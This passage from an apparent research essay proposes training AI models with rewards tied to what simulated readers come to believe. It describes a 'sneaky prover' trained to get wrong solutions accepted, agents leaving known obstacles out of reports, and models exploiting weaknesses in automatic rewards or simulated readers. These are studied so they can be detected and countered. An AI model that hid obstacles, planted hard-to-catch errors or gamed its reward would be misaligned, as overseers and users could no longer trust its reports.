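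- A "sneaky prover" earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

Each round, the verifier learns from the provers' latest solutions, and the provers then adapt to the new verifier. Without a sneaky prover, the verifier might learn to accept any solution that looks tidy. The sneaky prover's solutions look tidy too, so the verifier has to learn a better way to tell the provers' solutions apart.

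Over many rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately. People's improvement with the helpful prover is encouraging because developers would release only that model, but the same training can also produce errors that people find especially hard to catch.

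### Obstacles missing from a report

People increasingly give AI agents long tasks and read only a report of the work. A report can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles in two alignment tests, such as a missing file that stopped the model from finishing part of a task. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other alignment tests.

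*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the company's summary, which refers to "known obstacles". The models had therefore come across these problems but did not report them. By contrast, a model that gets a historical date wrong may have no sign of the error.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex. This suggests that the models can report obstacles but don't do so reliably by default. Adding instructions is easy, but the same model may still leave out obstacles in another product whose instructions don't cover them.

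Training models on reader approval could encourage such omissions, because a report of finished work pleases readers more than a report of a problem. However, OpenAI's finding does not show what caused the omissions.

A belief reward would discourage these omissions only if the list of questions covered them. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five files, one of which is missing, and the model summarises the other four without mentioning the missing file. Every claim in the summary could be true, so a score based only on those claims could be perfect.

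Suppose the list includes the question of whether the summary covers all five files, and one file is missing. A user who is 95% sure that it covers them all has a squared error of 0.90. If the report opened with a note that a file was missing and the user's belief fell to 5%, the error would be less than 0.01. Developers can create such cases by removing files, so they would know the right answer.

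### Simulated readers and real ones

The main objection to these methods is that a simulated reader may not have a real reader's weaknesses. The model would then learn to satisfy the simulation without helping people.

A simulated reader may know more than the people it represents. Suppose a model wrongly says that the First Punic War ended in 243 BCE. A simulated reader that has learned the correct date, 241 BCE, might give the model's answer a 5% chance of being right however it is worded. Training would then not reward the model for expressing doubt, even though doubt could help a person who knows nothing about the war. That person might be 90% sure of the date if the reply states it plainly and 40% sure if the reply expresses doubt, so the expressed doubt would reduce their squared error from 0.81 to 0.16.

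A simulated reader may also pay more attention than a person. It might lower its confidence because of a single "perhaps" in a long reply, but people reading for another purpose often miss even a longer challenge to a false statement. The model being trained could then earn its full reward with hedges that most people would not notice.

The model and the simulated reader could even come to use phrases differently from people. If "fairly sure" accompanied wrong answers often enough during training, the simulated reader might come to treat it as a warning, while people would still take it as a sign of confidence. This could happen only if the simulated reader also learned during training, as Kirchner and colleagues' verifier did. A fixed reader could still misinterpret phrases, but its interpretations wouldn't change during training.

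In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the simulated reader (the verifier) and real readers responded differently to the sneaky prover's solutions, probably because the verifier had learned from many of them and the real readers had not.

A simulated reader that shares human weaknesses can still be unsafe if the reward is wrong. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the automatic reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings, compared with 0.63 between one person's ratings and another's, so it predicted a person's ratings almost as well as another person's ratings did. But it rewarded programs that looked correct, so the model learned to exploit the same weakness that people had. A belief reward would have made that weakness useful, because the model would have lost points whenever the simulated reader accepted a wrong program.

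Researchers can check a simulated reader before training by giving it and a group of non-experts the same answers, some with a hedge on the false claim, some with a hedge on a true claim and some with no hedge. If the simulated reader's beliefs change in the same way as the non-experts' beliefs, it is probably responding to the wording much as they do. Band and colleagues did a related check by comparing simulated estimates with those of online workers.

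They should repeat this comparison after training, because a simulated reader may agree with people about ordinary answers but not about the unusual ones that the trained model has learned to write. Testing the model with a different simulated reader, one not used in training, can show whether the model has learned signals that only the original reader responds to. This costs less than a test with people but cannot replace it, because two language models may share a weakness that people lack.

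Researchers can also test people at several points during training, as Kirchner and colleagues did. If the simulated reader's score keeps improving while people's judgement stops improving or gets worse, the model is probably exploiting the simulation. Researchers should report separately how often people accept true claims and how often they accept false ones.

Such tests need far fewer people than training would. To detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of false claims that people accept, researchers would need about 390 judgements of false claims for each version of the model. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With one false claim in each answer, people would read about 780 answers across the two versions, or somewhat more if each person read several. Wen and colleagues used 8,525 questions just for the reinforcement learning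 stage of one experiment.

The people in these tests should also read as they would in daily life. Researchers could give them a task, such as writing a short account of the war, without telling them to look for errors, and ask only afterwards which claims they believed.
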